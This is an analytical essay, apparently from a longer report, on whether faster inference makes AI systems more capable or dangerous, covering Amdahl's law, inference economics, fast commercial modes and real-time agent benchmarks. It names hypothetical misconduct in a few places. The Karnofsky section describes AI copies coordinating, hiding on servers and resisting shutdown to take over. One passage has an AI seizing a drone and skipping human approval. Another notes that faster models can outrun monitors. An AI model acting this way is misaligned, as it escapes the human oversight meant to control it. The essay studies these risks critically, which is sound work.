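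Thought experiments like these can show that an idea is coherent or that a general claim is false. The dog example refutes the claim that enough speed always produces insight. The captive example is a plausible case in which speed helps a great deal. Neither can be used to estimate how quickly the returns to thinking diminish in a real program, and people's intuitions about such quantities are a poor guide. One reader of Critch's post calculated from the frame rates that the video slows the scene by a factor of only about 26, yet the people already look like statues. A viewer gets much the same impression whether the speaker means a hundredfold or a ten-million-fold difference.

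### A fast program that can't plan or remember

Running a bounded policy faster does not improve its planning. Suppose Vinge's captive can think for at most ten minutes at a time and then forgets everything. In three years the captive makes about 158,000 attempts, each from the same starting point. If the policy has no randomness and the masters haven't moved, every attempt produces the same advice. With some randomness the attempts differ, and one may be unusually good, but the captive can't compare it with the others or build on it.

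The result changes if the captive can write on the wall. The captive can then begin each ten-minute session by reading the notes from earlier ones, and so work on a single plan for three years. The poodles' tape matters for the same reason. A cap on computation per decision limits the thinking behind a whole project only if the program has nowhere to store its work. A file that it edits today and opens tomorrow can serve as memory, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

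| What the fast program has to do | Capped thought, no lasting memory | Capped thought, with lasting notes | Uncapped thought and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| React before an opponent does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle many separate cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learn from its failed attempts | No | Yes, through its notes | Yes |
| Carry out a long plan | Only if each situation makes the next step clear | Yes, if each step fits within the cap | Yes |
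| Design a better program | Very unlikely | Only if it is capable enough | Only if it is capable enough |

The first row doesn't depend on wisdom. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern argues that a controller's speed, its intelligence, and the power and accuracy of the machine it controls can each make up for a lack of the others. Gwern's clearest example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It sees which shape a person's hand is forming and makes the winning shape before the person can tell that it waited. Its rule has only three entries, one for each shape, yet it may win every round.

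Gwern gives other examples, such as traders who lose money because a rival is a nanosecond faster, and AI players of the strategy game StarCraft that win through superhuman control of individual units. A virus is "a very stupid thing indeed", Gwern writes, but it reproduces too fast for many of its adversaries. A small speed advantage may therefore have a disproportionate effect in an adversarial setting. But the advantage eventually stops growing. Once the robot can see the person's hand in time, a camera ten times faster doesn't help it win more rounds. Gwern also notes that a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

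Such a rule works because someone has already found the right response to each situation. The reading-group guide makes a similar point about companies, which tend to act much more slowly than their employees. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company as a whole does no new thinking. Its managers decided months or years earlier where to put staff and what the staff should do. A trained program may likewise contain the results of a lot of earlier computation. A bounded policy can therefore respond skillfully to the situations it was built for, and a speed-up lets it do so more often, but it doesn't prepare the policy for new kinds of situations.

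Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical actions either. A reader of Critch's post describes a military drone that normally waits for a human operator's approval before firing. An AI system that took control could skip the wait, but the drone would still fly at its usual speed. Flying 100 times faster would take about 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

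Another reader names two advantages that a very fast human-level AI would have over a person. It could talk with thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. It could also consider every sentence from several angles, and even check facts online, and still seem to reply immediately. A capped program would keep the first advantage but lose most of the second. Without notes, it also couldn't use what it learned in one conversation to persuade the next person.

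### Large numbers instead of high speed

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AI systems could defeat humanity without being faster or wiser than people. He supposes that a company develops such a system around 2036. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using published estimates of how much each takes, Karnofsky calculates that the company could run several hundred million copies on its training hardware for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

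The copies could then earn money and pay for more hardware. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a similar number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the Internet. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to do this and coordinate. They might recruit human allies, hide their activity on a company's servers, and obtain property where nobody could easily shut them down. The interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) presents the same concern as an AI "population explosion".

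Karnofsky's argument avoids the question of how fast a single mind can run, but it still depends on planning and memory. The copies have to keep a secret for months, remember whom they have recruited and wait for a good opportunity. Several hundred million copies of a capped program without memory could send vast numbers of fraudulent messages, but they couldn't organize such a conspiracy. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, calls the conclusion plausible but questions whether it needs so many copies. If that is right, the danger comes mainly from what each copy can do.

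It is also unclear how much more a group achieves as it grows. The reading-group guide compares one person working at ten times normal speed with ten people working in parallel. The fast person finds a single fact on the Internet ten times sooner, while the ten people may be only a little quicker than one person at normal speed. Groups also spend time communicating. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, though a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

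A commenter on the guide used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. But such lists may include a similar number of advances from each period however much people discover. A graphene researcher replied that the easy experiments come first and each later one is harder, and doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The estimate is a reason not to assume that a hundred times as many researchers will make discoveries a hundred times as fast, but it can't show that extra researchers add nothing.

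### Waiting for the rest of the world

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the belief that thinking is enough to get things done, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Researchers need new data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against the real thing.

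*Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, makes this objection quantitative. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a project's time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 80% of a project's time, making the thinking ten times faster makes the whole project 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6 times faster. Even unlimited thinking speed makes it only five times faster, because a fifth of the original time remains. The payment model with a slow supplier database was an example, since it spent 40 of its 50 seconds computing.

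| Share of the project that is thinking | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human has little advantage over one that runs 100 times faster, unless the project is almost all thinking. The difference matters a great deal for tasks like proving a theorem, or searching for a flaw in software that an attacker can run on the same fast machine. The danger from a fast mind therefore depends on whether a harmful project can avoid slow steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

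A fixed wait in each design cycle also prevents the speed explosion, though growth is still very fast. Suppose 80% of each two-year cycle is thinking and the remaining 0.4 years goes to manufacturing, which doesn't get faster. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1.2, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.6. After four years, when speed would be infinite under the original argument, the machines are only eight times faster than at the start. Later doublings take about five months each, so after ten years the machines are about 130,000 times faster, compared with 32 times if speed had kept doubling every two years.

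Kelly's argument is weaker where people have already collected the data. He quotes a scenario in which an AI system works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders artificial proteins from laboratories by e-mail, and two days later uses them to build tiny machines. Since then, AI has learned to predict the structures of most natural proteins. *The Problem*, a statement of the case for extreme risk from AI, cites this prediction task as one where AI systems spent little or no time level with experts before overtaking them. The AI needed structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, but it made many later experiments unnecessary.

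The share of a project spent waiting can therefore change, and Amdahl's law gives the right answer only for a project whose steps stay the same. A fast researcher might choose experiments more carefully, run several at once, or use a simulation to rule out the least promising ones. If extra thought halves the waiting time in a project that was 80% thinking and 20% waiting, the maximum speedup rises from five times to ten.

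Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, extend the argument from laboratories to institutions. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and getting people to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, Vinge's captive might stop benefiting from further thought long before the three years were over.

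Some of these waits apply only to those who obey the rules. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments among the limits on what AI could achieve. He says that many things are impossible "without breaking laws, harming humans, or messing up society" and that an AI with good aims wouldn't want to do those things. A program with bad aims might skip the trials, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and goods to arrive. So evidence that medicine can't advance a thousand times faster is only partly reassuring about how fast an attack could happen.

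### Forecasts of faster research

Several forecasts of AI progress assume large speed-ups in thinking and much smaller ones in results. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The company's progress on algorithms becomes only about four times faster, because other parts of the research hold it back and extra programming adds less and less. Under Amdahl's law, this corresponds to speeding up 75–78% of the work. Progress becomes much faster later in the scenario, but by then the AI systems are also better researchers than any human, so the gains no longer come from speed alone.

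In a thought experiment from the same year, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland argue that the gain could be larger. They imagine a "slow corporation" that does AI research with the same total computing power as a normal company but has fewer researchers and only a week to work instead of a year. Most people would expect it to achieve much less. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that a company with many more researchers who think much faster should achieve correspondingly more than a normal one.

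Slowing researchers' thinking changes the length of a project by a larger factor than speeding it up by the same amount. Suppose again that 80% of a project is thinking, and that everything else takes the same time as before. If the researchers think 50 times more slowly, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 50, or about 40 times as long. If they think 50 times faster, it takes 0.2 + 0.8/50, or 0.216 of the original time, which is only about 4.6 times faster. It is therefore reasonable to expect the slow company to do terribly without expecting a very fast one to do correspondingly well. The slow company example does show that thinking time matters to AI research today. To learn how much faster the research could go, one would have to measure how long the experiments take and how much careful planning can reduce their number.

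Amodei's forecast for biology also assumes a much smaller gain in results than in speed. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that works 10 to 100 times faster than a human, and expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up produces that result if it applies to 91% of the work. The forecast assumes greater intelligence as well as speed, because his definition of "powerful AI" includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats this definition as the starting point for a discussion of risks.

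*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and suggests that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, progress would have to be 25 times faster than normal. Even if thinking took no time, that would be possible only if waits made up no more than 4% of the process, or if AI systems found ways to shorten them. The report predicts that consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions would follow one another rapidly. Even a fraction of that acceleration would leave governments far less time for each decision.

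Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) addresses the common objection that AI systems would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. That conclusion applies to AI systems that developers keep training on new data. A program with fixed weights and a cap on thought per decision would do its existing work faster on faster hardware, but it wouldn't contribute to the acceleration unless someone used its output to build a better program.

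## How the same AI model is made faster, and whether it stays the same

AI companies already sell the same model at different speeds. As of late 2026, the fastest services for leading models generate hundreds of tokens a second, compared with about 50 to 80 for ordinary service. Some ways of reaching these speeds leave the model's policy unchanged, but others alter it, and customers may not notice.

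### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can't work on the tenth token before it has the ninth, because the ninth is part of its input. *Serial speed* is how many of these steps the model completes per second in a single answer. *Parallel capacity* is how many tokens per second the hardware produces for all users together.

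Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates what limits each. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. If it can do both at once, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (size of weights / memory speed) and (operations per token × users / operations per second)

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. A single H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so fetching all the weights, which it must do for each token, takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most about 200 tokens a second with this model, and its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

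Operators fill the idle time by serving many users in a *batch*. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. With 300 users, the arithmetic takes about as long as the fetching, so total output rises to about 60,000 tokens a second and nobody's answer slows down. With 600 users, each step takes twice as long, so total output stays the same and every answer comes at half the speed.

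Sharing a chip slows each user's answer more when conversations are long, because the chip also has to fetch stored data about each user's text. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 244 GB of weights. If each conversation is 100,000 tokens long, the chip must read another 36 GB per user for every new token. It reads 280 GB per step for one user and 964 GB for twenty. Going from one user to twenty therefore raises total output almost sixfold, but each answer takes about 3.4 times as long.

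Splitting the weights among several chips reduces the time needed to fetch them, since each chip holds only a part. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and this step takes longer as more chips are added. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips and slows to about 160 on 100 chips.

Extra chips therefore increase capacity much more than serial speed. In Erdil's full calculation, eight H100s can efficiently serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at 61 tokens a second each. The highest speed for a single user is 122 tokens a second, which takes 48 chips. Those 48 chips could instead produce about 21,000 tokens a second across 348 users. The single-user case is extreme, since adding a few more users would hardly slow down the first one. But it helps explain why a company that buys ten times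 as many chips mostly gets more parallel copies rather than a model that runs ten times faster.

### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* is one way to raise serial speed. A small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The check takes little extra time because the chip fetches the large model's weights only once for the whole group.

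Suppose the large model gives a token the probability p and the small model gives it q. The small model proposes a token at random according to q, and the software accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). If the software rejects the token, it discards the later proposals too and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, scaled to add up to 1.

In the payment example, suppose the next token is either "approve" or "block". The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The small model proposes "approve" too often, so the software accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9. It always accepts "block", because 0.3/0.1 is greater than 1. The difference p − q is −0.2 for "approve" and 0.2 for "block". Only "block" has a positive difference, which scales to a probability of 1, so the software replaces every rejected "approve" with "block".

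| Token | Large model, p | Small model, q | Proposed and accepted | Added by redrawing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| block | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.3 |

The totals are exactly the large model's probabilities. A token is proposed and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which equals the smaller of p and q. The total probability of a rejection equals the sum of the positive parts of p − q over all tokens. This cancels the scaling used in the redraw, so redrawing adds exactly max(0, p − q). The two amounts add up to p for any p and q. The same holds for each later token given the ones before it, so the whole answer has the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

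With a bad small model, the software rejects more proposals and the method saves less time, but the answers don't get worse. The proof doesn't cover looser versions of the method, in which an operator accepts near misses to gain more speed.

In the example the software accepts 80% of proposals, and Erdil found typical rates of 70–90% for pairs of Llama models. If the small model proposes four tokens at a time, each round produces an average of (1 − 0.8⁴)/(1 − 0.8) = 2.95 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, a round takes as long as 1.4 ordinary steps, so the text appears about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil's full calculation gives a similar gain for Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a slightly higher cost per token.

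### Products that sell speed and thought separately

*Fast mode*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes a setting that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from Claude Opus 5.5 at a higher price, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The setting mainly speeds up writing, and the wait for the first token stays about the same, so a model that checks payments by reading a long file and writing a one-word verdict would gain little. Each response records the speed used, so an operator can later tell which decisions were made in fast mode.

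The amount of thinking is set separately from speed. In its guide to Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with a lower effort level on straightforward tasks. If the answers then get worse, the lower effort is more likely to be the cause than fast mode. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a separate Fast mode at twice the usual price.

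According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the company renamed its "priority" service on July 30, 2026 and made it faster for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Requests for "priority" still work, so a program that already used the service with GPT-5.6 Sol would have become faster that day without any change to its code.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a larger speed-up, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than standard, at up to 750 tokens a second, for a small group of customers. It uses chips from Cerebras, each made from an entire silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) says the wafer holds the weights beside the circuits that use them and can move 21 petabytes (21,000 trillion bytes) a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each token's calculation passes through several in turn.

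Cerebras says the fast version uses the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard service. In Cerebras's tests on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, the fast version finished 5.6 times faster than the standard one. If the model wrote 14 times faster, then by Amdahl's law, writing took up about 88% of the original time.

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports no loss of quality on GDPval. But Cerebras calls its sample of tasks "quality-matched". If the company selected tasks on which both versions did equally well, the result shows how much time the fast version saves, but not whether the two are equally good in general. Er also reports that Ultrafast answered 2,500 difficult exam questions in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how running faster affects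 either one.

OpenAI's announcement mentions no safety tests of the faster service. If the policy is the same, OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol should still be a good guide to what the model chooses, such as whether it refuses to write malware. They are a poorer guide to whether a person or a monitoring program can stop it in time when it writes 14 times faster. OpenAI suggests using the service to assess financial transactions and to help engineers during outages, where mistakes can be costly. It says that its own engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment, and that the preview will help it study how customers use the speed.

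Fast service no longer depends on unusual chips. On October 1, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced a version of the newer GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia chips and writes up to eight times faster than the standard version. OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips. The faster version is available to developers and to some ChatGPT and Codex users, so such speeds are no longer limited to a small preview.

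### How the policy can change unnoticed

The simplest way to offer a faster model is to use a smaller one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. The smaller model makes minimal edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. A team that switched to it for speed might end up with more untested code, but because the model skips tests by default, not because it is faster. OpenAI evaluated this model separately and concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching the company's threshold for high capability in cybersecurity or biology.

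If a Claude Code user turns on fast mode with a model that doesn't support it, such as Haiku, the program switches to an Opus model and stays on it after the user turns fast mode off. The program shows a message that fast mode is on, but someone who compared the agent's work before and after would be comparing two models, and might credit speed with an improvement that came from the larger model.

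Operators can also keep the model but store its weights less precisely, for example in 8 bits each instead of 16, so the chip has less data to fetch. Erdil estimates that an efficient setup for Llama 3 70B would write 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit weights and 122 with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights also changes the model's probabilities slightly, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely. Most payments might get the same decision as before, while a few borderline ones get a different one. The product may keep the same name, so customers can't tell that the weights have changed unless the provider discloses the precision.

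Even with identical weights and precision, results can depend on how many other people are using the service. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Chips may add numbers in a different order when they process a different number of requests together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and one changed token early in the model's working can lead to a different conclusion. A fast service that processes requests in smaller batches may therefore answer some prompts differently, though there is no particular reason to expect its answers to be worse on average.

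The program around the model can change the result much more. Suppose an agent has ten minutes for a task, and each step takes 30 seconds of writing and 10 seconds of waiting for a tool. The agent can complete 15 steps. If the model writes 14 times faster, a step takes about 12 seconds and the agent can complete 49. The model's policy at each step is the same, but the agent can run more tests and correct more mistakes. It also has more opportunities to do damage. A limit of 15 steps would keep the amount of work the same at either speed, as a token cap does for a single decision.

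People may also give a faster model more to do. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI expects them to fit several rounds into a working day. Such a team could get better results because of the extra rounds, even if the model's individual answers are no better.

A customer could check the claim that a fast service runs the same model as the standard one by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. This would reveal a large change, such as a smaller model under the same name, but a difference in rare errors is much harder to detect. If the standard service makes one bad error in 10,000 decisions and the fast one makes two, a test of 50,000 decisions on each would find about five errors in the standard service and ten in the fast one, a gap that could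 easily be due to chance.

### How much faster serial generation could become

Past estimates of the limit have been too low. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the older forum post, calculated that a large model needs about 200 large matrix multiplications, one after another, for each token. At 100 microseconds each, that allows about 50 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips is up to 15 times faster than that. The post assumed that operators would use ordinary hardware and keep their chips busy, so its figure was closer to an economic limit than a physical one.

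The serial speed of ordinary chips has improved slowly. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the H100, raised it by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. Communication delays between chips are a large part of the reason, and faster memory doesn't remove them. Chips from Groq, another specialist company, have about 24 times the memory speed of an H100, but Groq's service was only two to three times faster than the fastest Nvidia service.

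The cloud company Gimlet wants to reach up to 3,000 tokens a second by dividing the work between Cerebras wafers and ordinary AI chips (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*). Cerebras already serves some openly available models at thousands of tokens a second. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 would be another fourfold increase in speed.

These speeds are still well below those in arguments about speed superintelligence. If 50 tokens a second is about 15 times as fast as a person speaks, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast's 750 is about 225 times as fast. Writing 10,000 times as fast as speech would take roughly 33,000 tokens a second, or 44 times that model's speed. Talking speed is only a rough measure of thinking speed, and a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

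In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern estimates that a programming task that takes 1,500 milliseconds on fast hardware might one day take 10. But only four of the ten routes he lists would leave the model unchanged: higher clock speeds, more specialized chips, chips with the weights built into the circuits, and entirely different hardware such as optical chips. The others change the task, shorten the model's reasoning, or compress or retrain the model. The 150-fold estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of how fast some capable program could be, and the speed-up for an unchanged model would probably be much smaller.

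A commenter on the forum post proposed a more extreme design, with a separate multiplication circuit for every connection in the model. It might run a million times faster than a brain, but a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The post's author objected that a chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometers. Light takes over three microseconds to travel a kilometer, so signals could cross the chip at most about 300,000 times a second. The commenter suggested spreading the work over thousands of smaller chips, each handling part of the model, but this mainly adds capacity, because each token still has to pass through all the layers in order. The commenter also doubted anyone would build such a machine, since slower systems that share their hardware earn far more from the same silicon and power.

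## Experiments with language models while the clock runs

The most direct way to learn how much a speed-up helps would be to run the same model on slow and fast hardware and compare what it achieves. Fast commercial services make this possible in principle, but they may differ from the standard ones in more than speed, and outsiders can't easily check. Several research groups have therefore kept the model the same and changed how fast its environment runs, usually in video games or on simulated websites. Slowing the environment to a quarter of its normal speed is nearly equivalent to running the model on hardware four times faster.

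### Three clocks

Most tests of AI agents stop the environment while the model thinks, so a slow decision costs nothing. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with two others in *Realtime-Bench*, a set of 30 web tasks and 20 games. They used three clocks:

- With a *paused clock*, the environment waits until the model acts.
- With a *wall clock*, the environment keeps moving for as long as the model really takes to answer, including any delay at the company that runs it.
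- With a *token clock*, the environment moves on by a fixed amount for each token the model writes, however long the computer takes.

Under the token clock, the delay before an action takes effect is

delay = tokens written before acting / tokens per simulated second

At 64 tokens per simulated second, a model that writes 640 tokens acts 10 seconds after the screenshot it is responding to. It does not receive the screenshots taken in between, and it bases its next decision on the latest one.

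Under the formula, researchers can shorten the delay in two ways. Raising the rate from 64 to 128 tokens per second is a speed-up, which halves the delay without changing how the model reasons. Lowering the reasoning effort shortens the delay because the model writes fewer tokens, but it may also change the decision. Researchers can distinguish the effect of speed from the effect of deliberation by varying the rate and the effort separately.

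The token clock assumes that thinking time is proportional to the number of tokens. Wen and colleagues, who had used such a clock a year earlier, tested this assumption on DeepSeek's commercial service. Each token took about 0.047 seconds, and the number of tokens explained more than 99% of the variation in running time. The fit would probably be worse for short answers, where sending and reading a screenshot makes up a larger share of the delay.

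Experiments that slow down the world and use a wall clock tend to overstate what faster hardware alone would achieve. Slowing the world leaves more time for everything between the input and the action, including network delays that a faster chip wouldn't shorten.

### The same model in slower and slower games

*Gym-Anything-RT*, by Aggarwal and Welleck, comes closest to a direct test of faster hardware. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play 100 small visual games at several speeds. In one game, the model has to enter a code by clicking the keys of a rotating on-screen keyboard, so a key may have moved by the time the model clicks.

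At very high reasoning effort, Astra completed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% when they ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% with the clock paused.

The first fourfold slowdown added 8 percentage points to the pass rate, the next added 31 and the last added 9. Agents of this kind often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so a modest speed-up may still leave them too slow for a game that changes every second. OpenAI's fast service for GPT-6 Astra generates text up to eight times faster than the standard one. If it cut the whole delay eightfold, the pass rate would presumably be between 17% and 48%.

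Extra effort helped little until the games slowed down. At normal speed, Astra completed 8% of them at low effort and 9% at very high effort. When the games ran 64 times slower, it completed 42% at low effort and 57% at very high effort. A faster machine therefore makes extra thought more useful, because the same amount of thought takes up less game time.

Speed would do much less for a weak model. The researchers also made a version of each game that poses the same problem but needs no quick reactions. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, completed 1% of the real-time games and only 2% of these easier versions, so slow answers were not its main problem.

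Allowing Astra to run code raised its pass rate at normal speed from 9% to 31%, a larger gain than it got from a fourfold slowdown. Astra did its slow thinking first, writing scripts that found the moving keys in screenshots and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. A limit on how fast a model writes therefore doesn't limit how fast it acts if it can run code.

### A capped agent and a planning agent

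Wen and colleagues used three games to test how much a speed-up helps a bounded policy compared with one that has no limit on its thinking. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake toward food, and in Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows a script. Each game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

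The *reactive* agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. In the tests of different speeds, it could write at most 4,000 tokens per decision. The *planning* agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length and then writes a list of moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, combined the two. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, over the three games at medium difficulty. Going down the rows is like running the agents on faster hardware.

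| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

An eightfold speed-up takes the planning agent from almost complete failure to the best score in the table. The reactive agent gains nothing, because the experiment caps it at 4,000 tokens, which fit into a step at every speed, and allows it only one move per step. Once a capped agent is always on time, a faster machine can help it only if the task also gives it more decisions to make.

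With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and was trapped three steps later. The planning agent had recognized the same trap, but it was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier.

R1 and V3 are different models, so the two agents differ in more than thinking time. Wen and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with its long reasoning switched on or off, which keeps the weights the same. On hard games, its score with long reasoning rose from less than 0.01 at 4,000 tokens per step to 0.81 at 32,000, while its score without long reasoning stayed at 0.42.

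A time limit in seconds, unlike a token limit, allows more thinking on faster hardware. A test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the game Freeway shows how much the extra thinking can matter. The researchers set the thinking budget equal to the length of a game step, measured in tokens, so a slower game allowed more thought. The score rose from 0.00 at 4,000 tokens per step to 0.93 at 32,000. With thinking switched off, it was 0.12 at every speed.

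AgileThinker runs both models at once. The planner keeps reasoning from one game step to the next. Near the end of each step, the reactive model reads the current game state and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move. This makes the planner's work useful before it is complete, somewhat as in an anytime program. When the two models had to share the output of a single model at 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker's average fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so its advantage didn't come mainly from running two models in parallel. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games at the fastest pace, however, AgileThinker scored slightly below the reactive agent alone.

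The "fast" games in this experiment were extremely slow by human standards. At 0.047 seconds per token, 4,000 tokens take about three minutes and 32,000 take about 25. The planning agent did well at Snake when it had 25 minutes for each move. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's service for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32,000 tokens would take 43 seconds, which is fast enough to review a payment but much too slow for an ordinary game of Snake.

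### When more thought makes the result worse

Tang and colleagues used tasks closer to ordinary computer work. In one, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In others, it has to buy a ticket or reserve a cinema seat while other customers take what is left. The researchers first varied how much time each token took, keeping six models at low reasoning effort. The figures are the percentage of the 50 tasks each model completed.

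| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |

The same speed-up helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 5 gained 26 points between 32 and 128 tokens a second, and Kimi-K3 gained 36, almost all of it between 64 and 128. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only 2, presumably because it already acted in time on most of the tasks it could do. Each task counts for two points, so small declines, such as GPT-Realtime-2's from 22% to 16%, could easily be due to chance.

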